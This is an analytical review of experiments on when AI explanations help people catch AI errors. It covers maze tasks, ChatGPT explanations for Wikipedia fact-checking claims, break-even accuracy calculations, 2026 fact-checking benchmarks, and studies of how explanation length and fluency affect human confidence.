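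This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of format than most comparisons of highlights with text, because a list of directions and a highlighted line can describe exactly the same route. A reader can follow a line by eye, but someone using directions has to keep their place in both the list and the maze, and match them move by move. The result shows that checking a route can take more effort in words. But a list of moves is a very limited kind of free text, with no facts, argument or attempt to persuade, and an argument about an LSAT question may well be easier to check in words than in highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues also recruited the people who read directions after the others, so participants were not randomly assigned to formats.

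The third experiment, with 31 more people on hard mazes, made errors even easier to see. For 16 of them, the highlighted route stopped where it hit a wall. For the other 15, it turned blue beyond the wall, and these people never accepted a wrong suggestion. Each person saw only three errors, though, so this result rests on very little data. An AI could hardly give this kind of help with its own mistakes, because a system that can mark exactly where its route fails could also reject the route. The color change is more like a spell-checker, a separate tool that flags errors in someone else's work.

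In the fourth experiment, each of 114 people solved some hard mazes for one cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents. Over-reliance was lower at 50 cents.

The table gives the estimated differences in over-reliance. A positive number means people accepted more wrong suggestions in the first condition named, and an interval that includes zero is compatible with no difference. The estimates appear to be in log-odds. If so, 1.74 means the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were nearly six times as high in the first condition.

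| Comparison | Maze | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion alone vs highlighted route | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Suggestion alone vs highlighted route | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Suggestion alone vs highlighted route | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written directions vs highlighted route | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written directions vs highlighted route | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
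| One-cent reward vs 50-cent reward | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

To measure how much people valued explanations, the last experiment had 76 people choose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The lower offer moved up or down after each of five choices, towards the amount at which the person would have no preference. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones. On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. Nineteen credits were worth only about two cents, but the preference is still informative because someone who plans to accept the suggestion unchecked has no reason to give up credits for an explanation.

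### Over-reliance as a choice

Researchers have often attributed over-reliance to mental shortcuts or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat it as partly a choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it. Accepting takes no effort but sometimes gives a wrong result. People will check more often when an explanation makes checking easier or when a right answer is worth more to them.

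Figures from the maze experiments give a rough estimate of how much people gain by checking the AI's answers. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a correct answer pays 50 cents, someone who catches and fixes every error earns on average 10 cents more per maze than someone who accepts every answer. If a correct answer pays one cent, the gain is a fifth of a cent, and few people would trace a route through a 50-by-50 maze for that.

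By the same reasoning, if the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, the gain from perfect checking at 50 cents would fall to half a cent. People who knew this would sensibly check less, and so accept a larger share of the remaining errors. The experiments did not test this prediction because the simulated AI was about equally accurate throughout.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also use the account to explain earlier failures. They suggest that in Bansal and colleagues' work, the reviews were too easy to need an explanation and the LSAT explanations were too hard to follow. This is plausible, but such reasons are easy to find once the results are known. Before the mazes, the same team had tried two studies with questions about Wikipedia text, a task much closer to checking a factual claim. The easy version highlighted the answer in a single paragraph, and the hard version highlighted it in a text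 of five paragraphs. They saw no large effect and stopped early. They concluded that five paragraphs were too easy to skim, and at least 7 of 17 people in one study and 17 of 57 in the other mentioned skimming, scanning or searching. Without a separate measure of effort, though, the account can fit almost any experiment in which explanations fail to help.

Explanations that are much easier to check than the task itself seem to be rare. Helena Vasconcelos, the lead author, made this point and added, "Maybe we need to build some," in *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

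### Written reasons for quiz questions

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested real free-text explanations on questions that people often can't answer from memory. Many of the questions came from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. Crowd workers answered a question, read a model's explanation and answered again. Five people answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer.

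They called an explanation useful if people were wrong before reading it and right afterwards. They called it not useful if people were wrong afterwards, whether it had misled them or failed to correct them. If people were right both times, its effect was unclear. The explanations came from GPT-3, an early large language model, and from two smaller models.

| StrategyQA | GPT-3 | T5-3B | T5-Large |
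|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own accuracy | 60.0% | 56.7% | 67.0% |
| People wrong before, right after (useful) | 20.3% | 18.1% | 15.1% |
| People right both times (unclear) | 53.9% | 46.7% | 40.8% |
| People wrong after (not useful) | 25.8% | 35.2% | 44.1% |

Across the three models, 17.8% of explanations were useful. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, 15.3% were useful, and people were wrong after reading 54.9% of them. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's chatbots. T5-Large answered the most questions correctly, but its readers were the least accurate, at about 56%, so a model can evidently answer questions correctly without explaining its answers usefully. People who read GPT-3's explanations were right about 74% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-3 itself, so they must have been right on at least 14%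 of the questions even though GPT-3 was wrong.

The definitions do not show how many people the explanations misled. If readers of T5-Large's explanations started out about as accurate as readers of GPT-3's, then T5-Large's explanations changed readers' answers from right to wrong on at least 13% of the questions. One unhelpful explanation concerned whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins. The correct answer is no, but the explanation suggested yes by describing Atkins as a musician who had recorded with 50 Cent and had a reputation as a good friend.

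Useful explanations also helped people answer rewordings and variations of the original question, while people who had read an unhelpful explanation often did worse on these than before. Joshi and colleagues then used this pattern to retrain T5-Large, rewarding it for explanations that helped another model answer related questions. The share of explanations that were useful rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, and people answered incorrectly after 40.2% of explanations, down from 44.1%. The model's own accuracy fell by two points.

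The researchers also looked for properties of explanations that predicted whether readers would answer correctly. They had workers rate explanations on eight properties, including grammar, factual accuracy, brevity, new information and whether the text gave away the answer. No single property was enough. The best pair was good grammar and giving away the answer, followed by brevity and new information, but the uncertainty around each pair was larger than its estimated effect. Combining six of the properties gave a better prediction, leaving out only whether the explanation avoided irrelevant made-up details and how closely it fit the model's own answer.

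Giving away the answer ranked near the top, which is a reason for caution about this way of measuring usefulness. An explanation can turn a wrong answer into a right one by telling people what to say, without helping them check anything. Participants also saw only the explanation, not the model's answer, so the study could not measure how often they accepted right and wrong verdicts.

### A date in a paragraph and a date in a source

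One explanation that Joshi and colleagues list as useful gave two wrong dates, placing the start of the Harlem Renaissance in the late 1600s and Capone's birth in 1888. The Harlem Renaissance, a Black cultural movement centered in New York, flourished in the 1920s, and Capone was born in 1899. People still correctly answered yes to the question.

A reader can check part of this explanation without looking anything up, because a movement that started before Capone's birth could have produced books for him to read. But the explanation gives no way to check the dates. Looking up Capone's year of birth takes about as long with the explanation as without it, so on this point it fails Fok and Weld's test. It still helps a little, because a reader who had no idea where to start can learn from it that two dates would answer the question.

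A quoted passage changes what the reader has to check. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted source. The reader no longer has to take the AI's word for it, but has to confirm that the passage is genuine and about the right person, and decide whether the source is reliable. The first two checks are quick if the original text is on the screen, but judging the source's reliability may be no easier than before.

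Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations*, a page of design guidance that builds on this idea, gives a similar example. Asked for the capital of Lebanon, an AI explains that, according to Wikipedia, Beirut is the capital and largest city. But a language model can write "according to Wikipedia" in front of any claim, as ChatGPT did with the ranking it invented for Joe Torre, so the attribution is evidence only when the user can see the source's own words.

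Experiments by Zhu and colleagues also suggest that explanations need outside information to make checking easier. On factual questions, rewriting an explanation with the results of an external fact-check helped their AI raters tell right answers from wrong ones. Changing its style or adding more accurate expressions of confidence did not consistently help.

Even a genuine quotation may support only part of a claim. Fok and Weld describe a maze where the question is which of three exits is closest. A route to one exit doesn't answer it, however easy the route is to follow, and they expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each of the three. Similarly, a quotation giving a manager's number of wins doesn't show that he ranks third unless the reader also has the other managers' totals. A quotation that fails to support a claim also doesn't show that the claim is false, just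 as a route that runs through a wall doesn't show that the maze has no solution.

### When people skip the check

Making a check easy doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it. *VArify* (2026), a paper on a tool for checking AI answers about food science, cites a study in which even experts in the relevant type of database trusted wrong answers too much when they came with a helpful-looking diagram. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people could consult the source document as a PDF, but those who also got an AI explanation accepted more of the AI's answers and were worse at detecting its errors. People may also mistake a partial check for a full one, as they perhaps did with Nguyen and colleagues' colored marks.

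Written steps can also be checkable in principle and still save the reader no work. Zhu and colleagues asked 19 students to judge answers to competition-level math problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. Both the difference and the sample were small, but the students could apparently judge the answers about as well without the working, even though mathematics is where written steps ought to help most.

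The simulated AI in the mazes also differs from a chatbot in ways that help the person checking. Its mistakes always appeared as a line through a wall, which anyone can recognize, whereas a false date looks just like a true one. Vasconcelos and colleagues also removed much of what might make an AI persuasive. They called it only "the AI", presented its answers as suggestions that people could reject, and gave no figure for its accuracy.

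The mazes provide little evidence about what happens when people don't check a persuasive explanation. The written directions did no measurable harm to people who ignored them, but ordinary prose may be more harmful. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), a study of people using AI to label text, participants who saw written explanations agreed with the AI's labels more often than those who did not. Checking such explanations takes a lot of reading, which people can avoid by agreeing with the label.

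## Checking Wikipedia claims with ChatGPT's explanations

Si and colleagues, who wrote about the Neptune and Joe Torre claims, tested how well people check facts with ChatGPT's explanations. They compared the explanations with passages from Wikipedia, which a search engine might offer.

The explanations came from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in the summer of 2023, so this result is about an old model. The experiment is still useful because the researchers reported separately how people did when ChatGPT was right and when it was wrong.

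### Claims written to fool people

The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of nearly 13,000 statements that Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues collected through a game among Google employees (*Fool Me Twice*, 2021). A player got a random Wikipedia page and wrote a true or false claim about it. Other players then saw two claims and had to pick the false one before time ran out. They lost points if they asked for evidence, and those points went to the claim's writer if they then answered correctly. Writers therefore did best with claims that people could settle only by reading the evidence. Players picked the wrong claim 20.4% of the time.

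Some claim writers changed one detail in an otherwise accurate statement. One wrote that animal hunts in the Colosseum continued until the 10th century, but the source mentions them only until 523. Others hid a true fact behind odd wording, for example by writing that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes "shuffled off this mortal coil in Massachusetts".

A few of the labels are open to dispute. Eisenschlos and colleagues looked at 50 claims that both players and models had got wrong, and found two with the wrong label and two that lacked a necessary piece of evidence. The dataset also labels as true a claim that the composer Darius Milhaud, who married his cousin, had a child who was his second cousin. By the usual definition, a cousin's child is a first cousin once removed, so an AI that rejected the claim on that basis would be marked wrong.

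Si and colleagues selected 200 claims for their experiment. Half were true, and each took at least two sentences from Wikipedia to verify or refute.

### Accuracy, time and ChatGPT's mistakes

The researchers recruited 80 crowdworkers and divided them into five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims as true or false, rated their confidence and explained their decision. The instructions discouraged them from looking anything up.

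One group saw only the claims. The passages group also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked most relevant. The explanation group saw a short paragraph by ChatGPT that included its verdict. The contrastive group saw two paragraphs by ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The combined group saw the ten passages and ChatGPT's explanation, which now cited them.

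ChatGPT had the same ten passages in its prompt when it wrote its explanations. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time with the passages and 59.5% of the time without them. People who saw only the claims were right about as often as ChatGPT was without the passages.

| Group | Right overall | Minutes per claim | Right when ChatGPT was right | Right when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | not stated | 61% | 49% |
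| Passages | 73% | 2.53 | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 74% | 1.01 | 87% | 35% |
| Contrastive | about 69% | not stated | 73% | 56% |
| Combined | about 77% | 2.7 | 87% | 43% |

The overall figures for the contrastive and combined groups are estimates, which weight the two right-hand columns by ChatGPT's accuracy of 78%.

On average, ChatGPT's explanations raised accuracy as much as the passages did, and people who used them took 60% less time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing and worse than the group with no help. Since each answer was either true or false, the explanation group accepted 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts, compared with 87% of its correct ones.

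The passages group never saw ChatGPT's verdicts but gave the same answer as ChatGPT on 79% of the claims ChatGPT got right and 46% of those it got wrong. Their d′ for telling right answers from wrong ones comes to about 0.91, compared with 0.74 for the explanation group and 0.25 for people who saw only the claims. Explanations and passages therefore both improved discrimination, and passages probably improved it somewhat more.

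People spent about as long on ChatGPT's wrong explanations as on its right ones, which suggests they did not notice that the wrong ones needed a closer look. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others wrote that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Yet the explanation group was less sure of its answers than the passages group, whether those answers were right or wrong.

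A person who accepted every one of ChatGPT's verdicts unread would have been right 78% of the time, more often than the explanation group.

### How people caught the errors

When people in the explanation group rejected a wrong verdict, their most common reason, in 40.7% of cases, was that ChatGPT had contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called the claim about Hughes false, then wrote that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx, which is what the claim says in fancier words. One participant remarked that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

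A reader can spot this kind of contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes, just as anyone can see that a maze route runs through a wall. The group rejected 35% of the wrong verdicts, and 40.7% of those rejections were based on self-contradiction. Self-contradiction therefore exposed only about 14% of ChatGPT's errors, or about ten judgments across the 16 people. Most of the other rejections came from guesses or from what people already knew.

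Personal knowledge also misled people. In 46.4% of the cases where someone rejected ChatGPT's correct verdict, they relied on personal knowledge or a guess. One participant who had toured Alcatraz seemed to remember a music room where well-behaved inmates could play, so they accepted a false claim about it that ChatGPT had rejected.

### Arguments for both sides

A contrastive explanation is meant to stop people from simply adopting the AI's answer. Si and colleagues showed the two paragraphs side by side and compared this to a debate in which each side speaks once.

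On claims that ChatGPT had got wrong, the contrastive group, which saw two-sided explanations, was right 56% of the time, compared with 35% for the explanation group. On claims that ChatGPT had got right, the contrastive group was less accurate (73% compared with 87%). Both differences were statistically significant. If these rates held for other systems, two-sided explanations would give higher overall accuracy than one-sided ones only if the AI was right less than 60% of the time.

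Contrastive explanations did not clearly improve discrimination either. The d′ is about 0.76 for the contrastive group and 0.74 for the explanation group. People in the contrastive group were less inclined to side with ChatGPT's usual verdict, whether it was right or wrong.

The Joe Torre claim shows why the choice was hard. Both paragraphs cited Wikipedia and gave his correct total of 2,326 wins, but one ranked him third and the other fifth. A reader without the passages cannot tell which ranking is correct.

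In 41.8% of cases, people based their decision on which side argued better. One participant thought the supporting paragraph was "trying too hard" to make the claim true. Judging this way can work if a model writes worse arguments for false conclusions, but it makes the decision depend on style.

In another 26.9% of cases, both paragraphs pointed to the same answer. One false claim was about the price paid for "the only verified original sled prop" from the film *Citizen Kane*. ChatGPT mentioned more than one sled even when arguing that the claim was true. Such slips helped people because GPT-3.5 was bad at arguing for a false claim, and a more capable model might not make them. Later experiments tested two-sided explanations with newer models, on exam questions and on sentences written by Google's Gemini.

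### Passages and an explanation together

People who saw both the explanation and the passages could read ChatGPT's answer quickly and then check it against the source. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than the passages group, so they evidently did not just read the explanation and move on. Most wrote that they had relied on the passages. When they rejected a wrong verdict, the passages were the reason in 63.5% of cases.

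People who saw both the passages and ChatGPT's explanation still accepted 57% of its wrong verdicts, compared with 65% in the explanation group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Adding the explanation to the passages raised accuracy by eight points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by eleven when it was wrong. d′ was nearly the same with and without the explanation (0.95 and 0.91), so the explanation mainly made people agree with ChatGPT more often, without making them much better at telling when it was right.

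The passages may have added little because ChatGPT had used them too, so any necessary sentence missing from the passages was also missing from the explanation. The ten passages lacked some of the needed evidence for 18.5% of the claims. ChatGPT was right on 67.6% of those claims and on 80.4% of the others, and people in every group that had help also did worse when evidence was missing. Reading the passages was also laborious, since the ten came to nearly 1,900 words and people had to click to open all but the first.

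Si and colleagues conclude that showing people both the explanations and the passages offers no benefit over showing the passages alone. With so few participants, it is safer to say that the study did not detect a benefit. The combined group's estimated accuracy, 77%, was the highest of the five groups.

### What the design leaves open

No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the experiment shows that people relied too much on the two together, but not that the explanation made them do so. People who accepted a wrong verdict may have been persuaded by the explanation, or they may have accepted the word "false" on its own. Cohen and colleagues did include a group that saw only the verdict, and in their experiment explanations helped people correct errors.

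The same gap affects the other comparisons. The passages group had evidence but no verdict, while the explanation group had a verdict but no original evidence. Contrastive explanations added the opposing argument and removed the single verdict, and either change could have reduced over-reliance. People who saw only the claims were right 49% of the time when ChatGPT was wrong, so removing the verdict alone might account for much of the rise from 35% to 56%.

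The experiment may also have made searching look less useful than it is. The passages came from a single automatic search, and people could not try different search terms or follow a link when something was missing.

The figures for ChatGPT's errors are based on few judgments. Each participant judged 20 claims, and ChatGPT's error rate was 22%, so each participant saw four or five claims that ChatGPT got wrong. That makes about 70 judgments per group. Given the reported spread between participants, the 19-point gap between passages and explanations on those claims could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 36 points. When ChatGPT was right, the 8-point advantage for explanations could be anywhere from a 2-point disadvantage to an 18-point advantage.

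### When explanations beat passages

How these two gaps balance depends on how often the AI is right. If p is its accuracy and the rates in the experiment stay fixed, the accuracy formula gives

with explanations: 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)

with passages: 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

The two are equal when 0.08p = 0.19(1 − p), so p = 0.19 ÷ 0.27, or about 70%. Above that, people are more accurate with explanations.

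| AI accuracy | People with explanations | People with passages | Accepting every verdict | AI errors accepted per 1,000 claims, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.2% | 69.0% | 60% | 260 |
| 70% | 71.4% | 71.5% | 70% | 195 |
| 78% | 75.6% | 73.5% | 78% | 143 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 76.5% | 90% | 65 |
| 95% | 84.4% | 77.8% | 95% | 33 |

In this calculation, people given passages become more accurate as the AI's accuracy, p, rises, even though they never see its output. That makes sense if p rises because the claims are easier, since they would be easier for people too. If instead a better AI checks the same claims, the passages group should stay at 73%, and the break-even point moves to about 73%. The uncertainty in the rates matters much more than this difference, because it could put the true break-even point well above or below 70%.

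In this calculation, people catch only about a third of the AI's errors, however accurate it is. Once the AI is right more than about 73% of the time, people would be more accurate if they accepted every verdict without reading the explanations. The explanations would then save time compared with passages, but they wouldn't give people a good way to check the AI.

### How accurate AI fact-checking is in 2026

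The best current systems are well above the break-even point on real-world claims if they can search the web. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026, which were too recent to be in the models' training data. Some claims came with images or videos. Half were false or misleading claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, and most of the rest were corrected versions written by AI. The models could not use sources published after the claim.

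| Model | Right without search | Right with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 90.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 77.1% |

Undecided answers counted as wrong, which lowers a cautious model's score. Companies have released stronger models since. These claims also differ from those in FoolMeTwice, so the gap between 78% and 90% is only a rough guide to progress. Testing new models on FoolMeTwice would not show conclusively how much models have improved, because its claims and labels have been public since 2021. Rothermel and colleagues found that models do noticeably worse on claims published after their training data ends.

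Accuracy still depends heavily on finding the right evidence. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compared older systems in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* and found that accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when people, rather than the systems, selected the evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model on Wikipedia claims. It was right on 74% to 81% of them when it searched a small store of relevant passages. Across that test and a similar one with claims from the web, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the model had to search full collections.

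A narrower task is to decide whether a given document supports a claim. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report that the best systems in November 2026 scored about 79.5% on a collection of eleven such tests. The score is the average of the share of supported claims a system accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. On the test with claims from Wikipedia, the best score was 87.1%. Hobbs and Hinson sell one of the leading systems, which accepted 82% of supported claims and rejected 77% of unsupported ones. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, tested GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from the same collection. It scored about 74% and approved 14% of the unsupported claims. It could probably do better, because they had it answer in one word, usually without reasoning first.

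How people phrase a question can matter more than which model they use. According to *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), leading chatbots correctly answered more than 90% of well-formed questions about recent news. When the questions contained a false detail, Grok 4 was right 70% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%. FoolMeTwice claims often contain a false detail among true ones, so average accuracy on ordinary questions may be a poor guide to accuracy on claims written to deceive.

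All these figures, including the 78% for GPT-3.5, are for verdicts, not the reasoning behind them. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) reports a small check on ten recent false claims, in which three models recognized most of the claims as incorrect, but the match between their reasoning and human reasoning ranged from 64.7% for GPT-5 to 11.8% for Qwen3-32B. Reasoning that differs from a person's is not necessarily wrong, but a reader who relies on the explanation needs sound reasoning as well as a correct verdict.

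### Why people may respond differently to newer models

The break-even calculation assumes that people would treat a 2026 model's explanations as they treated GPT-3.5's. One reason to doubt this is that GPT-3.5 exposed about 14% of its errors by contradicting itself. If a better model never contradicted itself and people accepted those wrong verdicts instead, they would catch only 21% of its errors, and the break-even point would rise to about 80%. Smaller models still contradict themselves. For example, Pavlíček and colleagues' model correctly reasoned that a claim about Labor Day was false, then gave the verdict "supported".

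People may also check less as an AI improves, since checking catches fewer mistakes when errors are rare. The remaining errors may also be on harder claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found no consistent sign that current models argue less persuasively for false claims than for true ones. On the other hand, people rejected 13% of GPT-3.5's correct verdicts, and better explanations could persuade some of them.

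The kind of error may have changed as well. *LiveFact* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.2 had evidence contradicting a false claim, it failed to call the claim false 16.55% of the time out of caution, and only 0.22% of the time because it made something up. A hesitant answer leaves more of the decision to the reader, who may still judge the claim wrongly. For example, when given a false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times, GPT-3.5 listed nine tours and concluded that the evidence did not support the claim. One participant, who also had the passages, found only a couple of tours in them and judged the claim true.

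## How the length and wording of an explanation change confidence

Many of the people who accepted ChatGPT's wrong verdicts on Wikipedia claims wrote that its explanations looked convincing. This may be partly because the explanations were long and sounded certain, and a model can write that way even when its answer is wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how length and expressed certainty affect readers' confidence. They also compared that confidence with the model's own, which readers don't normally see.

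A language model calculates a probability for each piece of text it might write next. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the highest probability among the letters A to D as the model's confidence in its answer. On trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability of the reply "true" as its confidence.

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered exam questions in ten subjects. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered trivia questions. Each of 301 participants saw 40 questions with one model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Of the participants, 122 saw the models' default explanations and 179 saw versions that varied in length and certainty.

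### Two ways to score confidence

Expected calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. The researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose a reader gives six answers a 90% chance of being right and four answers a 60% chance, and three answers in each group are right. The reader was 40 percentage points too confident about the first group and 15 points too doubtful about the second, so the error is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.30, where zero is a perfect score.

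The area under the curve, or AUC, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one:

AUC = pairs in which the right answer got the higher rating ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

Suppose a reader rates three right answers at 95%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones at 90% and 50%. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs, and the right answer has the higher rating in four of them, so the AUC is 0.67. Random ratings would give 0.5 on average, and rating every right answer above every wrong one would give 1.

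A reader can have no calibration error and still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, someone who gives every answer a 55% chance of being right, when 55% of the answers are right, would not know which ones to check.

### The gap between readers and models

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| Calibration error, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
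| Calibration error, readers | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| AUC, model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, readers | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the default explanations did only slightly better than guessing at telling them apart. Under the usual assumptions, these readers' AUC corresponds to a d′ between 0.3 and 0.4, about half that of the people who read ChatGPT's explanations of Wikipedia claims. Most of the readers knew little about the exam subjects, and those who rated themselves more knowledgeable were not measurably better at spotting GPT-3.5's errors.

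Readers of the exam answers were mostly too confident, but the choice of questions may have exaggerated this. To get a similar number of questions at each level of model confidence, the researchers included more hard ones than a random sample would contain. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. A reader who knew from experience that chatbots usually get trivia right would have looked overconfident. This does not explain the result for PaLM 2, whose accuracy was about the same on the full set of exam questions (51%) as on the selected ones.

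Steyvers and colleagues did not report separately how often people accepted right and wrong answers. On the exam questions, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The model was usually much more accurate than that, so people tended to reject its weaker answers, but the answers they chose instead were no more accurate.

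### Longer explanations

In the second experiment, the models wrote explanations with three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") and three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and the level of certainty in about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

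People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare statements, and most confident in answers with long explanations. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the data were about four times as likely if length had no effect on this ability as if it had one.

Both figures are lower than those for the default explanations, probably because the researchers assigned the levels of certainty without regard to the model's confidence. The phrase "I am sure" was as likely to appear with a low-confidence answer as with a high-confidence one, which would have misled anyone who took it seriously.

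The longer explanations also contained more reasons, so the experiment does not show whether people responded to the length or were persuaded by the additional reasons. Either way, the longer explanations made them more confident in both right and wrong answers.

Newer studies of length have less consistent results. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, had 24 professionals judge 15 answers by GPT-5 to questions from a critical thinking test. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words. In seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion to a wrong one and left the reasoning as it was.

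| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 71.5% | 81.1% | 79.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 75.5% | 45.8% | 69.3% |

Medium-length answers look best, but each length had only two or three wrong answers on average, and these were for different questions. The errors in the medium group may have been easier to spot. It is more striking that participants often accepted wrong answers even though the reasoning in every one contradicted the conclusion. Some participants noticed "a switch at the end", but many trusted the steps and accepted the conclusion anyway.

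In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of conversations with a chatbot, neither the length nor the readability of the answers predicted how far people's confidence shifted. But tailoring the answers to the user added only 21 words, a much smaller increase than the one from nine words to 115. The tailoring also changed the content, so the study could not isolate the effect of length.

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people which of two answers they found more trustworthy, and many chose the objectively worse one when it was clearer, more detailed or more practical.

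An openly persuasive tone seems to add little to people's reliance on AI. Marusich and colleagues asked participants to predict exam results and incomes, and had GPT-4o write neutral, somewhat persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations of similar length. The neutral explanations raised reliance most. The increase was smaller for the somewhat persuasive ones and tapered off for the extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off.

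### Why easy reading and empty reasons might persuade

Steyvers and colleagues suspect that their participants read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of accuracy. Older psychology experiments make this plausible, although few involved software and none involved a chatbot.

Some research concerns processing fluency, or how easily a person takes in information. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 students statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or slightly harder to read. Students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the harder-to-read ones true at about the chance rate. Color was unrelated to whether a statement was true, so the students had apparently mistaken ease of reading for a sign of truth. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations,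 compared with about 0.49 for repeating a statement.

People can also learn to associate ease of processing with falsehood instead of truth. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught participants this association, and the training worked better when the ease came from color contrast than when it came from repetition. A chatbot's users would have trouble learning to link ease with either truth or falsehood, because its wrong answers are usually as easy to read as its right ones.

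It is mostly an assumption that the findings on colored text apply to chatbots. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, write that users mistake fluency and length for accuracy, but cite other work for this. Their own experiment recorded how 77 people worked with a chatbot that gave them planted misinformation, and did not vary how fluent the text was. A direct test would present the same facts and reasons in both smooth and clumsy prose. The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues did not do this, because all of its explanations were fluent.

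A second line of research concerns reasons that contain no information. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), experimenters asked people to let them go first at a photocopier. According to the writer James Clear, 60% agreed when given no reason, 94% when given a real one, and 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier.

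This result held only for a small favor, though people often cite it as proof that any reason will work. When the experimenter had many more pages to copy, giving an empty reason worked no better than giving none. In a partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), compliance depended on what kind of reason people heard, so they must have paid some attention to it. By analogy, an empty explanation should work best when the reader doesn't much care about the answer.

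In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) had thirty people use a prototype that recommended food with no explanation, a real one or an empty one. They found that empty explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones. With so few people, though, the study could have missed a sizable difference. It also measured how much people said they trusted the system, not whether they caught its mistakes.

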